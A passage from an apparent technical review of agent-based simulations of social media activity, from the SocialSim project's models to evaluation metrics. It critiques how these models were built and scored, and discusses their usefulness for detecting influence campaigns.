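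Reach also depends on how a platform ranks content, which the platform can change overnight. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the ranking system that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2023. For each tweet it might show a user, the system predicts the probability that the user will reply, retweet, like and so on, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. A 2 per cent chance of a reply therefore added 0.27 to a tweet's score, as much as a 27 per cent chance of a retweet. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0, so the same 2 per cent chance now adds 0.10. A simulation calibrated on the older data would give tweets that provoke replies too large an audience, even if users' behaviour had not changed.

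### The missing record of exposures

Event logs record what people did but not what they saw. If ten people shared a post, the log has the same ten lines whether a hundred people saw it or only twenty, but the chance of sharing the post after seeing it was 10 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

*Estimating Exposure to Information on Social Networks* (2022) explains that working out who could have seen a post requires knowing who shared it and who is connected to whom, but the connections are often not public. Even a complete record of connections would miss much of the possible exposure, because users are also shown posts from accounts they don't follow. Li and Gao report that X considers about 1,500 tweets each time it assembles a user's main timeline, and that only around half of them come from accounts the user follows.

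Without exposure data, it is also hard to tell who influenced whom. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* ranked users twice by how many reshares they had caused, first crediting every reshare to the original poster, as platform data do, and then inferring the likely chains of resharing. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.45 to 0.61 on Bluesky and 0.19 to 0.33 on Twitter. An analyst can't tell which ranking is better because no true ranking exists to check them against. Records of clicks would help but would not settle every case, since someone may notice a story because a friend reshared it and then press the share button on the original.

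Researchers in the European Union may eventually get better data. *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025), a summary by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, lists "content exposure and engagement history" among the data that approved researchers can request from platforms if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. The portal for requests opened in October 2025. But according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026), platforms have delayed or refused requests even for public data, and the new rules do not settle which categories of data platforms must provide.

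The Deep Agent team had no such records in 2018, so one of its two main models does not use exposures and bases its choices on activity and popularity. The other estimates influence from the timing of users' actions.

### The Multiplexity-Based Model

The Multiplexity-Based Model, or MBM, simulates a growing network with a separate layer for each type of action. The network links users to repositories on GitHub, to subreddits on Reddit and to other users on Twitter. Each user or target has a fitness score, which starts at 1 and determines how likely it is to gain new links:

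fitness = number of actions / age

A user with 40 actions and an age of 20 has a fitness of 2. If the user's age reaches 40 with no further actions, fitness drops to 1. "Age" here is a number that the program adjusts according to recent activity, so it can differ from the time since someone joined. At each time step, the program does three things:

1. **Node selection.** It picks the users who will act, from those already in the network and a pool of newcomers. The rate at which newcomers arrive comes from the data.
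2. **Interaction.** It pairs each of these users with a target, and fitter targets have better odds. If three repositories have fitness scores of 6, 3 and 1, their chances are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A second random draw picks the type of action, with common types more likely.
3. **Update.** It recalculates ages, fitness scores and the popularity of each action type, and removes users and links that have faded.

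Popular repositories attract more activity, which makes them more popular still, but ageing stops them from dominating forever. Garibay and colleagues justify the ageing by noting that people with too much to read tend to pay more attention to recent activity.

This makes the MBM a questionable tool for studying fake popularity. Thirty fake stars increase a repository's activity as much as thirty real ones, so organic users become more likely to choose it even if none of them could have noticed the stars. The manipulation works because the modeller assumed that popularity attracts people, so running the simulation provides no further evidence that it does.

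The published description also has a problem with age. Garibay and colleagues want inactive users to lose fitness fastest, but their equation does the opposite:

new age = old age + 1 − (time since last action × fitness)

A user with 20 actions and an age of 10 has a fitness of 20 / 10 = 2. If that user last acted three steps ago, the new age is 10 + 1 − (3 × 2) = 5, and fitness doubles to 4. A second version of the equation, a page later, replaces fitness with the current time plus one, which would give the same user an age of −292 at step 100. The program presumably used some other rule, which nobody could reconstruct from the paper alone.

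### The Multi-Action Cascade Model

The Multi-Action Cascade Model (MACM) tracks individual messages. When an agent acts, the agents it influences receive a message with the acting agent's name, the type of action and the conversation. Each recipient may then start a new conversation, contribute to the existing one or share it. Garibay and colleagues' version also allows deletion.

The sender and the receiver can each take three actions, so there are nine links from one user to another. For example, Ana's retweets might prompt Ben to reply, while her own tweets have no effect on him. This improves on the classical rules, in which a person has either adopted something or not.

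The model estimates the strength of each link with a measure called transfer entropy. Imagine two forecasts of whether Ben will act in the next hour. One uses only what Ben did in the last hour, and the other also uses what Ana did. Transfer entropy measures how much better the second forecast is on average, and it is zero if knowing about Ana does not help. In the usual notation:

T(Ana → Ben) = Σ P(*b*′, *b*, *a*) × log [P(*b*′ | *b*, *a*) / P(*b*′ | *b*)]

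Here *a* and *b* record whether Ana and Ben acted in one hour, *b*′ records whether Ben acted in the next hour, and the sum runs over all combinations of these values. The fraction compares the probability of what Ben did with and without knowledge of Ana.

The calculation needs no follower map or record of who retweeted whom, so it can link people who do not follow each other, or a tweet about a security flaw to a repair on GitHub the next hour. Senevirathna and colleagues used it to compare cryptocurrency communities on GitHub and Twitter. Seven of the nine links followed similar patterns on the two platforms. The other two, between contributing and sharing, differed, which they attributed to the importance of code contributions on GitHub and retweets on Twitter, a difference in use that the shared action categories do not show.

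Transfer entropy measures whether one person's timing helps to predict another's, which can happen without influence. If Ana and Ben both post when the price of a cryptocurrency jumps, and Ana usually checks the price an hour before Ben does, she will appear to influence him. If one organiser schedules two fake accounts to post an hour apart, the first will likewise appear to influence the second. The measure therefore can't distinguish a leader with a genuine follower from two fake accounts run by the same person, a distinction that is important to an analyst looking for campaigns.

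The project's papers also disagree on how to turn transfer entropy into a probability. Gunaratne, Baral and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Information Overload on Online Conversation Dynamics*, divide it by the entropy of Ben's activity, a measure of how unpredictable Ben is. They use the result as the chance that Ben responds to a message from Ana. If Ana's activity does not help to predict Ben's, the chance is zero. Garibay and colleagues instead print:

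new probability = old probability + ε / (1 + T)

The ε is random noise related to changes in the two users' activity. Here, a larger transfer entropy (T) only makes the probability change less from one step to the next. When T is 0, the probability changes by the full amount of the noise, and when T is 3, it changes by a quarter of that amount. Someone with no measurable influence on Ben could therefore have a high probability of triggering an action by Ben, if the old probability was high. Both papers call their model the MACM, but they can't both be describing the same calculation.

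Even the ratio is not really a probability. A follow-up paper, *Inferring mechanisms of response prioritization on social media under information overload* (Gunaratne, Rand and Garibay, 2021), calculated it from the cases in which both people act. Suppose Ana acts in half of all hours. Ben acts in 2 per cent of the hours that follow one in which Ana acts and in 1 per cent of the others, with no other pattern. The ratio is then 4.6 per cent, so the simulated Ben would respond to Ana more than twice as often as the real Ben does anything in the hours after she acts.

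### A limit on attention

*Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf, 2014) examines how the number of tweets people receive affects their retweeting, using data on 5.7 million active Twitter users in 2009. The chance that a user retweeted any given tweet was roughly constant up to about 30 incoming tweets an hour. Above 30, it was proportional to the hourly number of tweets raised to the power −0.65, so going from 60 tweets an hour to 120 cuts the chance for each tweet by 36 per cent.

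Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues could reconstruct each feed because Twitter then showed the newest tweets first, but they could not see which tweets people read. The threshold of 30 may be different now that an algorithm orders the feed.

Gunaratne and colleagues built this limit into the MACM by giving each agent a queue of messages that it might respond to. The queue has a maximum capacity, and overload reduces the agent's current capacity:

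excess = messages waiting − maximum capacity

new capacity = old capacity − excess^α

The exponent α sets how harsh the penalty is. If an agent has a maximum capacity of 30 and 50 messages waiting, the excess is 20. With an exponent of 0.8, the penalty is 20^0.8, or about 11, so capacity falls to about 19 and the agent loses the 31 oldest messages. If the number waiting is below the maximum, there is no excess and capacity stays at the maximum.

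Under these equations, an agent's capacity never recovers. If 50 messages are waiting in the next hour too, capacity falls to 8, and after a third such hour it reaches zero and the agent never responds again. Gunaratne and colleagues acknowledge the lack of recovery but expected it to make little difference over a simulated month. That seems doubtful, since people regain some attention overnight. The lack of recovery would matter a lot in a simulated campaign, because an organiser could permanently silence ordinary users by flooding them with messages for three hours.

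In the simulations, agents ended up with a capacity of at most seven tweets an hour. Gunaratne and colleagues connect this with the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven items at a time. But capacity in the model can only fall, so a low number is to be expected, and the match with Miller's estimate may be a coincidence.

### The Electroneum test

Gunaratne and colleagues tested the model on 1,661 Twitter accounts that discussed the cryptocurrency Electroneum. They estimated the influence links from 85,083 events between February and May 2018, then simulated June hour by hour.

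The accounts average about 51 events each over 2,880 hours. They form almost 2.8 million ordered pairs, each with nine possible links. With so little activity behind each estimate, two accounts' actions will often appear related by chance, so some of the influence in the model is probably noise.

Gunaratne and colleagues chose the capacity and the exponent by testing all 70 combinations of seven maximum capacities (5 to 35) and ten exponents (0 to 0.9). They ran each combination ten times and compared the size, shape and number of participants of the simulated conversations with those of the real conversations from June. A maximum capacity of 30 and an exponent of 0.8 gave the best average match.

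They used June, which they call a holdout period, to pick the best of the 70 combinations. It was a holdout only for the influence links, which came from earlier months. The test therefore shows that someone who already has June's data can tune the model to resemble June in some respects, but not how well the tuned model would forecast July. A fair test would have been to fix both numbers and then simulate July.

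The best-fitting capacity was 30, the same as the threshold that Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues found in different data. This is modest evidence for the model, because only seven capacities were tested and several other combinations matched the number of participants about as well. Neither parameter visibly changed the shape of the conversations, so the fit offers little help to an analyst who wants to know whether a story will spread from one hub or from friend to friend.

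The 2021 follow-up examined another assumption, that overloaded users drop the oldest messages first. Gunaratne and colleagues studied sixteen very active Twitter users who discussed software vulnerabilities. For eight of them, a program evolved thousands of priority rules from nine factors, including how recent a message was and how popular the conversation and the person who started it were. The best twenty rules were nearly tied, with errors between 7.66 and 7.68.

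They then tried a few rules on the other eight users. Putting the newest messages first did no better than shuffling the queue, but a rule that favoured new messages in conversations started by less popular people did better. So the original assumption was not enough on its own, though the test covered only eight people, all unusually active. The paper also gives the maximum capacity as 30 in one place and 80 in another, which makes it hard to know how overloaded the simulated users were.

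### How Deep Agent scored

Garibay and colleagues ran both models on all three subjects of the December 2018 challenge. The datasets ranged from 74,074 tweets about vulnerabilities to 214 million GitHub events in cybersecurity repositories. Besides past activity, the models received data on outside events from the test period. A forecaster would not have that data in advance, so the scores somewhat overstate how well the models would predict.

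The team also tried mixing in replayed history. A third model, Sampled Historical Data, copies users' recent activity forward in time, much like a replay baseline. For the mixed versions, the team added 10 per cent of its output to the full models and 90 per cent to "pruned" models, which keep only the most influential users. The errors below run from 0 to 1, with lower numbers better:

| Measure | MBM | MBM with replay | Pruned MACM | Pruned MACM with replay |
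|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes in the network | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Number of links | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| How links are distributed | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Daily pattern of events | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Most popular content | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Most popular users | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Most active users | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

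These scores are rescaled, so 0.98 does not mean that 98 per cent of the names were wrong, and comparing scores within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. Every version had an error of 0.15 or less on ten of the eleven whole-network measures. The exception was the distribution of links, which describes how unequally connected users are. All four versions did badly at predicting which users would be most active or popular.

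A simulation can get the number of links right while putting the wrong accounts at the top. This is a problem for anyone worried about influence campaigns, which try to make particular accounts or stories prominent. Because such a model usually fails to predict the top accounts, its failure to predict an account's rise is hardly any evidence that the rise was artificial.

Adding replay usually reduced the error. Of the 45 measures, the error fell on 27 and rose on 13 for the MBM, and fell on 33 and rose on 8 for the pruned MACM. Replay helped most often with content. It probably helped partly because the busiest users one month tend to be busy the next. But the table has no column for replay alone, so it doesn't show whether adding the agents improved on simply copying past activity.

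Garibay and colleagues write that pruning improved the MBM but did not work for the MACM. Their table seems to show the opposite, since it is supposed to report each model's best performance but lists the MBM unpruned and the MACM pruned. The text or the labels may be wrong. Readers can't settle the matter from the table because it doesn't compare pruned and unpruned versions of the same model.

A government that accuses someone of manipulation should be able to explain why, so it would help if more explainable models also performed better. The paper also concludes that its results support this idea, but it reports no measure of how explainable each model is. Without replay, the MBM had the lower error on 21 measures and the pruned MACM on 18, with six ties, so neither was clearly more accurate. Replay improved results most consistently, but it doesn't explain why people act as they do. The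 project had also planned to give its agents emotions, limited rationality and social ties, yet neither model's published equations contain a term for emotion.

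## Agents trained on users' past records

The Deep Agent team added past activity to its models, but another SocialSim team based its models on it. Its members estimated each agent's habits from that user's own event log, without a theory of why people star or retweet things. This gives an agent a realistic routine, but the log covers only situations the user has already been in, and a new influence campaign may be different from all of them.

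### Six ways to simulate a GitHub user

Blythe and colleagues took this approach in the GitHub simulation of 3 million users described earlier. They trained their agents on data from August 2017 and the second half of January 2018, then simulated February 2018. Samples of tens or hundreds of thousands of agents would have needed less computing power, but they gave inconsistent and often misleading results.

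They compared six models:

- The null model is a replay baseline. It repeats the two weeks before the test with new dates.
- In the baseline model, each agent acts at its user's past rate. It picks a type of action and, separately, a repository, each as often as the user did.
- The ground-event model picks the action and the repository together, as a pair.
- The preferential attachment model changes how agents star and fork. The agent finds another user who has worked on one of the same repositories, then picks something from that user's record, favouring popular users and repositories.
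- The link-prediction model looks for patterns in who has worked on what and uses them to predict new pairings of users and repositories.
- The Bayesian model first decides whether the next action comes from a new or an existing user, then chooses a kind of action and a repository. A user's past activity loses half its weight every 30 days.

Suppose a developer's log contains eight additions of code to her own repository and two stars for someone else's. The baseline model chooses her action and her repository independently, so she adds code 80 per cent of the time and chooses the other person's repository 20 per cent of the time. This gives a 16 per cent chance that her next action is to add code to a repository she has only starred. The ground-event model never produces that action, because it repeats only the combinations in her log.

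The baseline, ground-event and preferential attachment models, which all use fixed frequencies for each user, did best overall. Blythe and colleagues attribute this to GitHub users changing their behaviour slowly and to each agent having its own record instead of a shared rule. These models were much better than the null and Bayesian models at predicting how many bug reports and similar issues each repository would get. The link-prediction model, which generalised across users, did poorly on most repository measures.

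No model was best on every measure. The Bayesian model did well at predicting the most popular users, and the null model beat more sophisticated agents at predicting the most popular repositories. About 30 per cent of the top 500 repositories change every month, and an agent with constant habits can't predict which ones will rise. The null model may have benefited from using only the latest two weeks of data. The paper is inconsistent about daily contributors to each repository. The null and link-prediction models have the lowest errors in its results, but according to its discussion, the fixed frequencies did better.

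Most of the agents made their best forecasts when trained on only one month of data, and longer histories made the forecasts worse. Blythe and colleagues also found that the most active users changed over time. They took the 200 most active users in a month and checked how many were also in the top 200 for the preceding period. More than 75 per cent were when that period was one month, but only 72 per cent for three months, 59 per cent for five and 56 per cent for seven. Training on such a short period is a drawback for studying manipulation, because if the last campaign took place in the summer, agents trained on January have no record of how users reacted to it.

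### The trouble with stars

People rarely star the same repository twice, so most of the stars they give next month will go to repositories they have not starred before. A ground-event agent can star only repositories its user has already starred, so it may produce the right number of stars, but all of them will be repeats.

Predicting which projects a user will interact with is hard. When Blythe and colleagues tested several link-prediction methods, the best one scored 0.48 out of 1 at predicting who would comment on which project's issues, but only 0.10 at predicting who would star which project. Random guessing scored 0.02 and 0.03, respectively.

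Suppose an organiser buys ten thousand stars for a new repository. Ground-event agents will ignore it because it is in nobody's record. Preferential attachment agents could respond if the fake accounts had also been active on projects that real users work on. But preferential attachment improved accuracy only slightly on ordinary GitHub data, so a modeller who chose between the two rules by test score alone might discard the one that lets organic users react to the fake stars. The popularity tests would not have revealed this mistake either, because they excluded repositories created during the test month.

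### The software underneath

The agents ran on two pieces of software that Blythe had helped build. DASH, short for Deterlab Agents Simulating Humans, came out of security research. DeterLab's *Human User Emulation using DASH* lists people managing passwords and operators controlling a power plant among DASH's earlier subjects. A DASH agent can have one module for deliberate reasoning and another for instinctive reactions, which lets a programmer model the effects of tiredness or time pressure. The fixed frequencies that did best on GitHub do not require this kind of psychological modeling.

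FARM, short for "Finding the Appropriate Level of Realism for Modeling" (Blythe, *FARM*), runs large numbers of such agents. When a simulation is too big for one computer, users may end up on a different machine from the repositories they work on, and the machines must keep exchanging updates. Blythe and Tregubov (2019), in *Farm architecture for distributed agent based social simulations*, reduce this problem by splitting the simulated platform itself across machines. Keeping users on the same machine as their usual repositories cut the running time by 67 per cent. After further savings in memory, the GitHub simulation ran in about 20 minutes on one machine with 64 gigabytes.

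### One agent's turn

On Twitter and Reddit, people mostly react to posts less than a week old, so an agent cannot simply repeat a user's past choices. Murić and colleagues therefore trained models to predict which new posts a user would respond to. Their system simulated about 200,000 users, and *Large-scale agent-based simulations of online social networks* (Murić, Tregubov and colleagues, 2022) describes it in more detail.

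An agent might represent, for example, a Twitter user interested in software security. When the agent reaches the front of the queue, it takes its turn, and the program then schedules its next turn based on the user's usual rate of activity.

The program next works out what the agent can see, which Murić and colleagues call its horizon. On Twitter and Reddit, a cascade stays visible for two days or for its estimated lifespan, whichever is shorter. When a cascade begins, the program sets its lifespan by copying one from the training data. On GitHub, repositories from the recent training data stay visible throughout. The rule depends on age, not on whom the agent follows, and Murić and colleagues call it naive. In such a simulation, a campaign could not keep even a popular tweet visible for more than two days by resharing it, so the organiser would have to keep starting new cascades.

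When an agent starts its own cascade, the program draws the new post's keywords, hashtags and links from the training data, so the post never contains a hashtag that is absent from that data.

If the agent responds to an existing cascade, a trained classifier estimates the probability that the agent will retweet each visible tweet. The classifier uses 84 facts about the user, including how often they tweet and how readily they retweet each of their contacts. It also uses facts about the tweet, such as its hashtags and the time of day, and how closely these match the user's interests. The agent then retweets the tweet with the highest probability. If three tweets score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04, it retweets the second, even though all three probabilities are low. A campaign whose tweets scored slightly above the rest could therefore get far more retweets than the small difference in scores would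 justify.

On GitHub, by contrast, a developer's rate of activity is fairly predictable, but their choice of repository is uncertain. Murić and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict how often a user would act on a repository, then used it in reverse. Given the user and the number of actions, the tree yields a range of properties that the repository should have, and the agent picks at random from the repositories that fit.

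### Learning without refusals

A classifier normally learns from both positive and negative examples, in this case posts that a user responded to and posts that the user saw and ignored. Event logs contain only the first kind, so Murić and colleagues used a method called positive-unlabelled learning.

For Reddit, the method pairs users with posts they commented on and marks these pairs as positive. It also pairs users with posts they did not comment on, but does not treat all of these unlabelled pairs as refusals, because the user might never have seen the post. Roughly, it treats an unlabelled pair as a probable "yes" if it resembles the positive pairs and as a probable "no" otherwise. If someone often comments on password leaks, the method counts a post about another leak as one they would probably have answered.

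Training agents on past records can't fully separate interest from opportunity. Someone may comment mostly in one subreddit because they love the subject or because Reddit keeps showing it to them. This may not matter for an ordinary forecast, since Reddit will probably show them much the same things next month. But an influence campaign tries to change what people see, and the two explanations then lead to different predictions.

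The Twitter classifier was right 92 per cent of the time on its test data. This means little unless we know how many of the test cases were retweets. If only 8 per cent were, a program that always predicted "no retweet" would be right just as often.

### Gains from learned choices

Murić and colleagues report that their system performed best in the challenge across a broad range of measures. They also compared it with a base model in which agents choose according to simple frequencies.

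One measure concerned the audience for a link, hashtag or keyword, meaning the number of different people who shared it. For each pair of platforms, they calculated how closely the audiences rose and fell together over time, then compared the results with those for the real platforms. Learned choices improved the score by about 23 per cent on average. The journal version shows how uneven the gains were. Higher scores are better here:

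| Measure | Base model | Learned choices on Twitter and Reddit | Learned choices on GitHub | Learned choices on Twitter and Reddit, with bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiences, within communities | 0.543 | 0.750 | 0.623 | 0.537 |
| Audiences, whole population | 0.666 | 0.757 | 0.662 | 0.689 |
| Shares, within communities | 0.551 | 0.725 | 0.610 | 0.647 |
| Shares, whole population | 0.774 | 0.644 | 0.456 | 0.676 |

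For the whole population, learned choices on Twitter and Reddit made the audiences more realistic but the number of shares less realistic. An analyst might therefore choose one model to estimate how many people a campaign reaches and another to estimate how many retweets it gets. All the models easily beat a replay of old data with the events in random order, but this is a weak baseline because shuffling destroys the timing that these scores measure.

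Murić and colleagues also acknowledge that learned models are harder to interpret than simple rules. They trained the classifiers separately and never tuned them by running the whole simulation, so errors that looked harmless in training may have caused problems when the simulation ran.

### Replaying bursts

When each agent acts at its own usual rate, the simulation lacks the sudden bursts of activity that follow a news event. Murić and colleagues added a second queue to supply them. They used an algorithm to find bursts in the training data and placed a sample in the queue. When a burst comes up, the program schedules extra actions for suitable agents, again copying the size, length and participants from past bursts.

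Combining bursts with learned choices nearly halved the error in how share counts on different platforms moved together, from 0.171 to 0.090. But according to the paper, adding bursts did not improve the measures of the bursts themselves, such as their size and the number of people involved. The shuffled replay did best on two of the five burst measures. Murić and colleagues conclude that "predicting bursts of events is hard without external signals".

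The burst scores are hard to trust. The paper defines them as errors in a correlation, which can't exceed 2 because correlations lie between −1 and 1. But the table lists errors as high as 142.857, which is 1 divided by 0.007, and the other burst figures also look like reciprocals of short decimals. If the table mistakenly shows the reciprocals of the errors, the ranking reverses, and the model with bursts alone becomes the best on three of the five measures.

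The conclusion about external signals is plausible either way. A replayed burst can have a realistic size and still fall on the wrong day, because the date of the next power cut can't be predicted from last month's log. Neither can a campaign's launch date, unless the organisers have a regular schedule.

### What a past record leaves out

New users have no past record, and they made almost 20 per cent of recent GitHub events in the data that Blythe and colleagues studied. One solution is to predict their behaviour from other facts, of which Blythe and colleagues collected 124. They found that the best predictor of how often someone adds code to an unfamiliar repository is whether they own it. *Simulating User-Level Twitter Activity with XGBoost and Probabilistic Hybrid Models* instead creates newcomers from a table of user archetypes. Neither method helps much with a new fake account, because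 its behaviour depends on its operator's plans.

Trained agents can handle some new situations. The Reddit model can interpret a keyword that was not in its training data by using the keyword's spelling and the words around it, so a newly named piece of malware need not cause errors. Murić and colleagues consider this ability to deal with new scenarios the main advantage of learned models.

A new tactic is harder for these agents to handle than a new word. In the earlier example of thirty fake accounts, the outcome depended on whether three contacts sharing a post have more effect on a user than one. The features that Murić and colleagues name cover the user, the post, its author and the match between them, but not how many of the user's contacts have shared the post. Adding that number would help only if its effect could be distinguished in the training data from the effect of similarity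 between friends, which was also the problem with the hashtag data.

### Agent types from Reddit

Researchers are still trying to base agents on better data. In *Constructing a Dataset to Support Agent-Based Modeling of Online Interactions*, Sittar, Češnovar and colleagues (2026) provide Reddit data for both rule-based agents and agents that use language models. Each agent represents a group of users with similar interests, whereas Blythe and colleagues gave every user a separate agent. There are 33 agents for technology, 14 for climate change and 7 for COVID-19, with names such as MaskUsage and ScienceTrust.

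Sittar and colleagues started with about 38.7 million posts and comments. They removed bots, off-topic material, deleted content and users with little activity, and kept at most the first ten comments under each post. This left about 720,000 posts and comments, less than 2 per cent of the total. The filtering made the data cleaner but less suitable for studying campaigns, because removing bots may also remove manipulators, and cutting threads off at ten comments removes most of the evidence about large cascades.

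Reddit does not publish who follows whom, so Sittar and colleagues inferred it from comments. If a user replied to someone in two separate periods, they labelled the user as "maybe" following that person. Three or more periods counted as "for sure". But people also reply repeatedly to those they disagree with. In the 105 discussion chains that Sittar and colleagues read, one of the two main patterns was a user stating an opinion and others arguing with it. The simulation could therefore include a persistent critic as a follower. It also leaves out people who read but never comment, as Sittar and colleagues acknowledge.

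The resulting networks differ by subject. The climate network has 35 links among its 14 agents, and some links run both ways. The technology network has only 40 links among 33 agents, all one-way. A modeller who fitted agents to one subject and used them for another would probably get the pattern of conversation wrong.

In about half of the chains, only one agent took part. Since each agent represents many people, a conversation within a group appears as one agent replying to itself. Such a simulation might show attention moving from one subject to another, but it can't show whether three fake contacts persuade someone when one does not, because it doesn't model individual users.

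### Asking about a future campaign

Few studies directly compare models based on theory with models based on data. In one of the more careful comparisons, *Where Does Theory Have It Right?*, Taghikhah, Filatova and Voinov (2021) built two versions of a model of shoppers choosing between organic and conventional wine in Sydney. Psychological theories determine the choices in one version, while the other uses statistical patterns from a survey of 1,003 residents. They tested a higher tax on conventional wine, an information campaign for organic wine, and both together. The two versions' predictions differed by only about 5 per cent.

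This suggests that a good theory can sometimes replace detailed data. But Taghikhah and colleagues designed the survey around the same theories, so the two versions had a lot in common. They also limit their conclusion to gradual changes in behaviour and think data are needed more when a whole system changes. A covert campaign with a new tactic may be more like a system-wide change than like a tax on wine.

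Many agents combine the two approaches. *The Matrix* (Bhattacharya, Ekanayake and colleagues, 2019) simulated 3 million GitHub users with agents based on ACT-R, a theory of human thought and memory. These agents choose actions by recalling events from users' logs, and older events are harder to recall. The theory therefore determines how the agents use the data. The same software could also run statistical agents and neural networks, but the paper left open whether more realistic psychology produces more accurate results.

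Neither approach is enough alone to estimate how a thousand fake stars would affect a repository. Ground-event agents do not react to popularity, so they would predict no extra organic stars from users who had never starred the repository. Agents with a hand-written rule that popularity attracts people would predict some, but the number would depend on how strong the modeller had made the rule.

The analyst could still use the logs for things a campaign is unlikely to change much, such as who is active, when, and on how many projects. The analyst could then write a rule by hand for how agents react to stars, and run the simulation with weak, moderate and strong versions of it. If the repository reaches GitHub's trending page in every case, the forecast does not depend much on the strength of the rule. If it gets there only under the strong version, the analyst needs evidence of how developers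 respond to stars before relying on the forecast.

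## Testing simulations against what users did next

How good a simulation looks on a held-out period depends on what the testers measure and which baseline they compare it with. A model that is off by 30 per cent is impressive if repeating last week's data would have been off by 80 per cent, but useless if repeating it would have been off by only 10 per cent.

### Users, communities and populations

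Suppose Ana and Cy belong to a cryptocurrency community on GitHub, while Ben works on software security. In the test week, Ana acts three times, Ben once and Cy not at all. The simulated log has no actions by Ana, one by Ben and three by Cy. Its totals are correct for the population (four actions) and for the two communities (three and one), but its counts for Ana and Cy are wrong. These errors don't matter if the goal is to predict how busy GitHub will be, but they do if an investigator suspects that Cy's account is fake.

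SocialSim's evaluators, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, scored simulations at all three levels. In *Modeling information diffusion in social media* (2023), Iamnitchi, Hall and colleagues give examples of such measures. A user-level measure might be whether a particular person passes on a message, and a population-level measure might be the total number of messages people share. According to Blythe and colleagues, the evaluators' questions in the GitHub challenge covered engagement, contributions, reputation, influence and popularity.

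Small decisions in the scoring code can change the result. One common score, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count heavily. Until October 2018, the evaluators' code compared only the users who appeared in both logs. In the example, only Ben appears in both, so the error would be zero. The revised code counts a missing user as having zero actions, which raises the error to about 2.4. Under the old rule, most of a simulation's active users could have been fictitious without any penalty on this score.

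### Rankings, proportions and totals

Rank-biased overlap compares two rankings, such as the real and simulated lists of the most popular users. It checks what share of names the lists have in common in first place, then in the top two, the top three and so on, and gives less weight to each further step:

overlap = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*^(*d* − 1) × *A*(*d*)

*A*(*d*) is the share of names in common among the top *d*, and *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the weights fall. Suppose the real top three are Ana, Ben and Cy. One simulation lists Ana, Dev and Ben, and another lists Ben, Ana and Dev, so both include two of the right three people. With *p* at 0.5 and the score rescaled for short lists, the simulation that puts Ana first scores 0.81 and the other scores 0.38.

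*A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this and related measures, all designed for rankings in which the early places matter most. The value of *p* determines how much more they matter. SocialSim's evaluators set *p* at 0.999 for the most active Twitter users, so agreement among the top 500 had 61 per cent as much weight as agreement on first place. A good score at that setting is weak evidence that a simulation can identify the top ten.

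Jensen-Shannon divergence compares proportions. If *P* is the real mix of actions, *Q* is the simulated mix and *M* is the average of the two, then:

divergence = ½ × *D*(*P*, *M*) + ½ × *D*(*Q*, *M*)

*D* uses logarithms to measure how far one mix is from another. If the logarithms are base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. If half of the real actions are tweets and half are retweets, but the simulation produces only retweets, the divergence is 0.31. If the simulation produces 60 per cent retweets, it is 0.007. *POSIM* (2026), a simulation of public opinion on social media, uses the measure to compare types of action. The measure ignores names and amounts, so a simulation with ten tweets and ten retweets gets a perfect score of 0 against a real log with a million of each.

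Absolute percentage error is the usual measure for totals:

error = |real total − forecast total| / real total × 100

If people post 1,000 tweets and the model predicts 900, the error is 10 per cent. A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100 per cent, which happens when the model predicts zero, but one that is too high can be off by thousands of per cent.

The reported error also depends on whether it is calculated on the combined total or averaged across topics. Suppose one topic gets 10 tweets and another gets 1,000, and a model predicts 100 and 910. Both totals are 1,010, so the error on the combined total is zero. The errors on the separate topics are 900 and 9 per cent, which average about 455 per cent. A paper could accurately report either zero or 455 per cent for the same forecast.

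### How a flat forecast wins

Errors in timing are harder to score. Suppose a topic gets 10 tweets a day for three days, 100 on the fourth day, and 10 a day for three more. One model predicts 23 tweets every day. Another predicts the spike at exactly the right size, but a day late:

| Measure of error | 23 tweets every day | Right spike, one day late |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly total | 0.6% | 0% |
| Average daily error | 22.1 | 25.7 |
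| Root mean squared error | 31.5 | 48.1 |
| Volatility error | 31.5 | 0 |
| Dynamic time warping | 155 | 0 |

The flat forecast predicts the weekly total almost perfectly and has lower daily error on both measures, although it contains no spike. The other forecast predicts the spike too late, which adds error on two days, the day of the real spike and the quiet day when it predicted one. A modeller who selects models by daily error will therefore tend to choose flat ones.

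In the Venezuelan data, Iamnitchi and colleagues compared two forecasts for tweets that linked Nicolás Maduro with drug trafficking. A simple statistical model had slightly lower average errors than a machine-learning model, but it predicted a nearly flat line and missed a spike that the machine-learning model caught. An analyst watching for unusual activity would have preferred the machine-learning model.

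The measures in the last two rows of the table give better scores to simulations with realistic spikes. Volatility error is the difference between the standard deviations of the real and predicted series, so it measures whether activity varies by the right amount. A related measure, skewness error, compares how lopsided the two series are. A few very busy hours among many quiet ones produce high skewness. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the two series in time to find the best match, then adds up the differences. Evaluators can also use an algorithm to mark bursts in both logs, then compare the size, length and timing of those bursts.

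These measures can give good scores to poor forecasts. A forecast with the real daily values in random order would have no volatility or skewness error. Dynamic time warping can give little penalty to a forecast that is three days late, even though that forecast wouldn't help a moderation team decide how many people should work on Tuesday. Iamnitchi and colleagues conclude that testers should choose measures to suit the purpose of the forecast. For a campaign, that probably means scoring the size and date of a burst separately, because a model may predict one well and the other badly.

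### Replay against ARIMA and Hawkes

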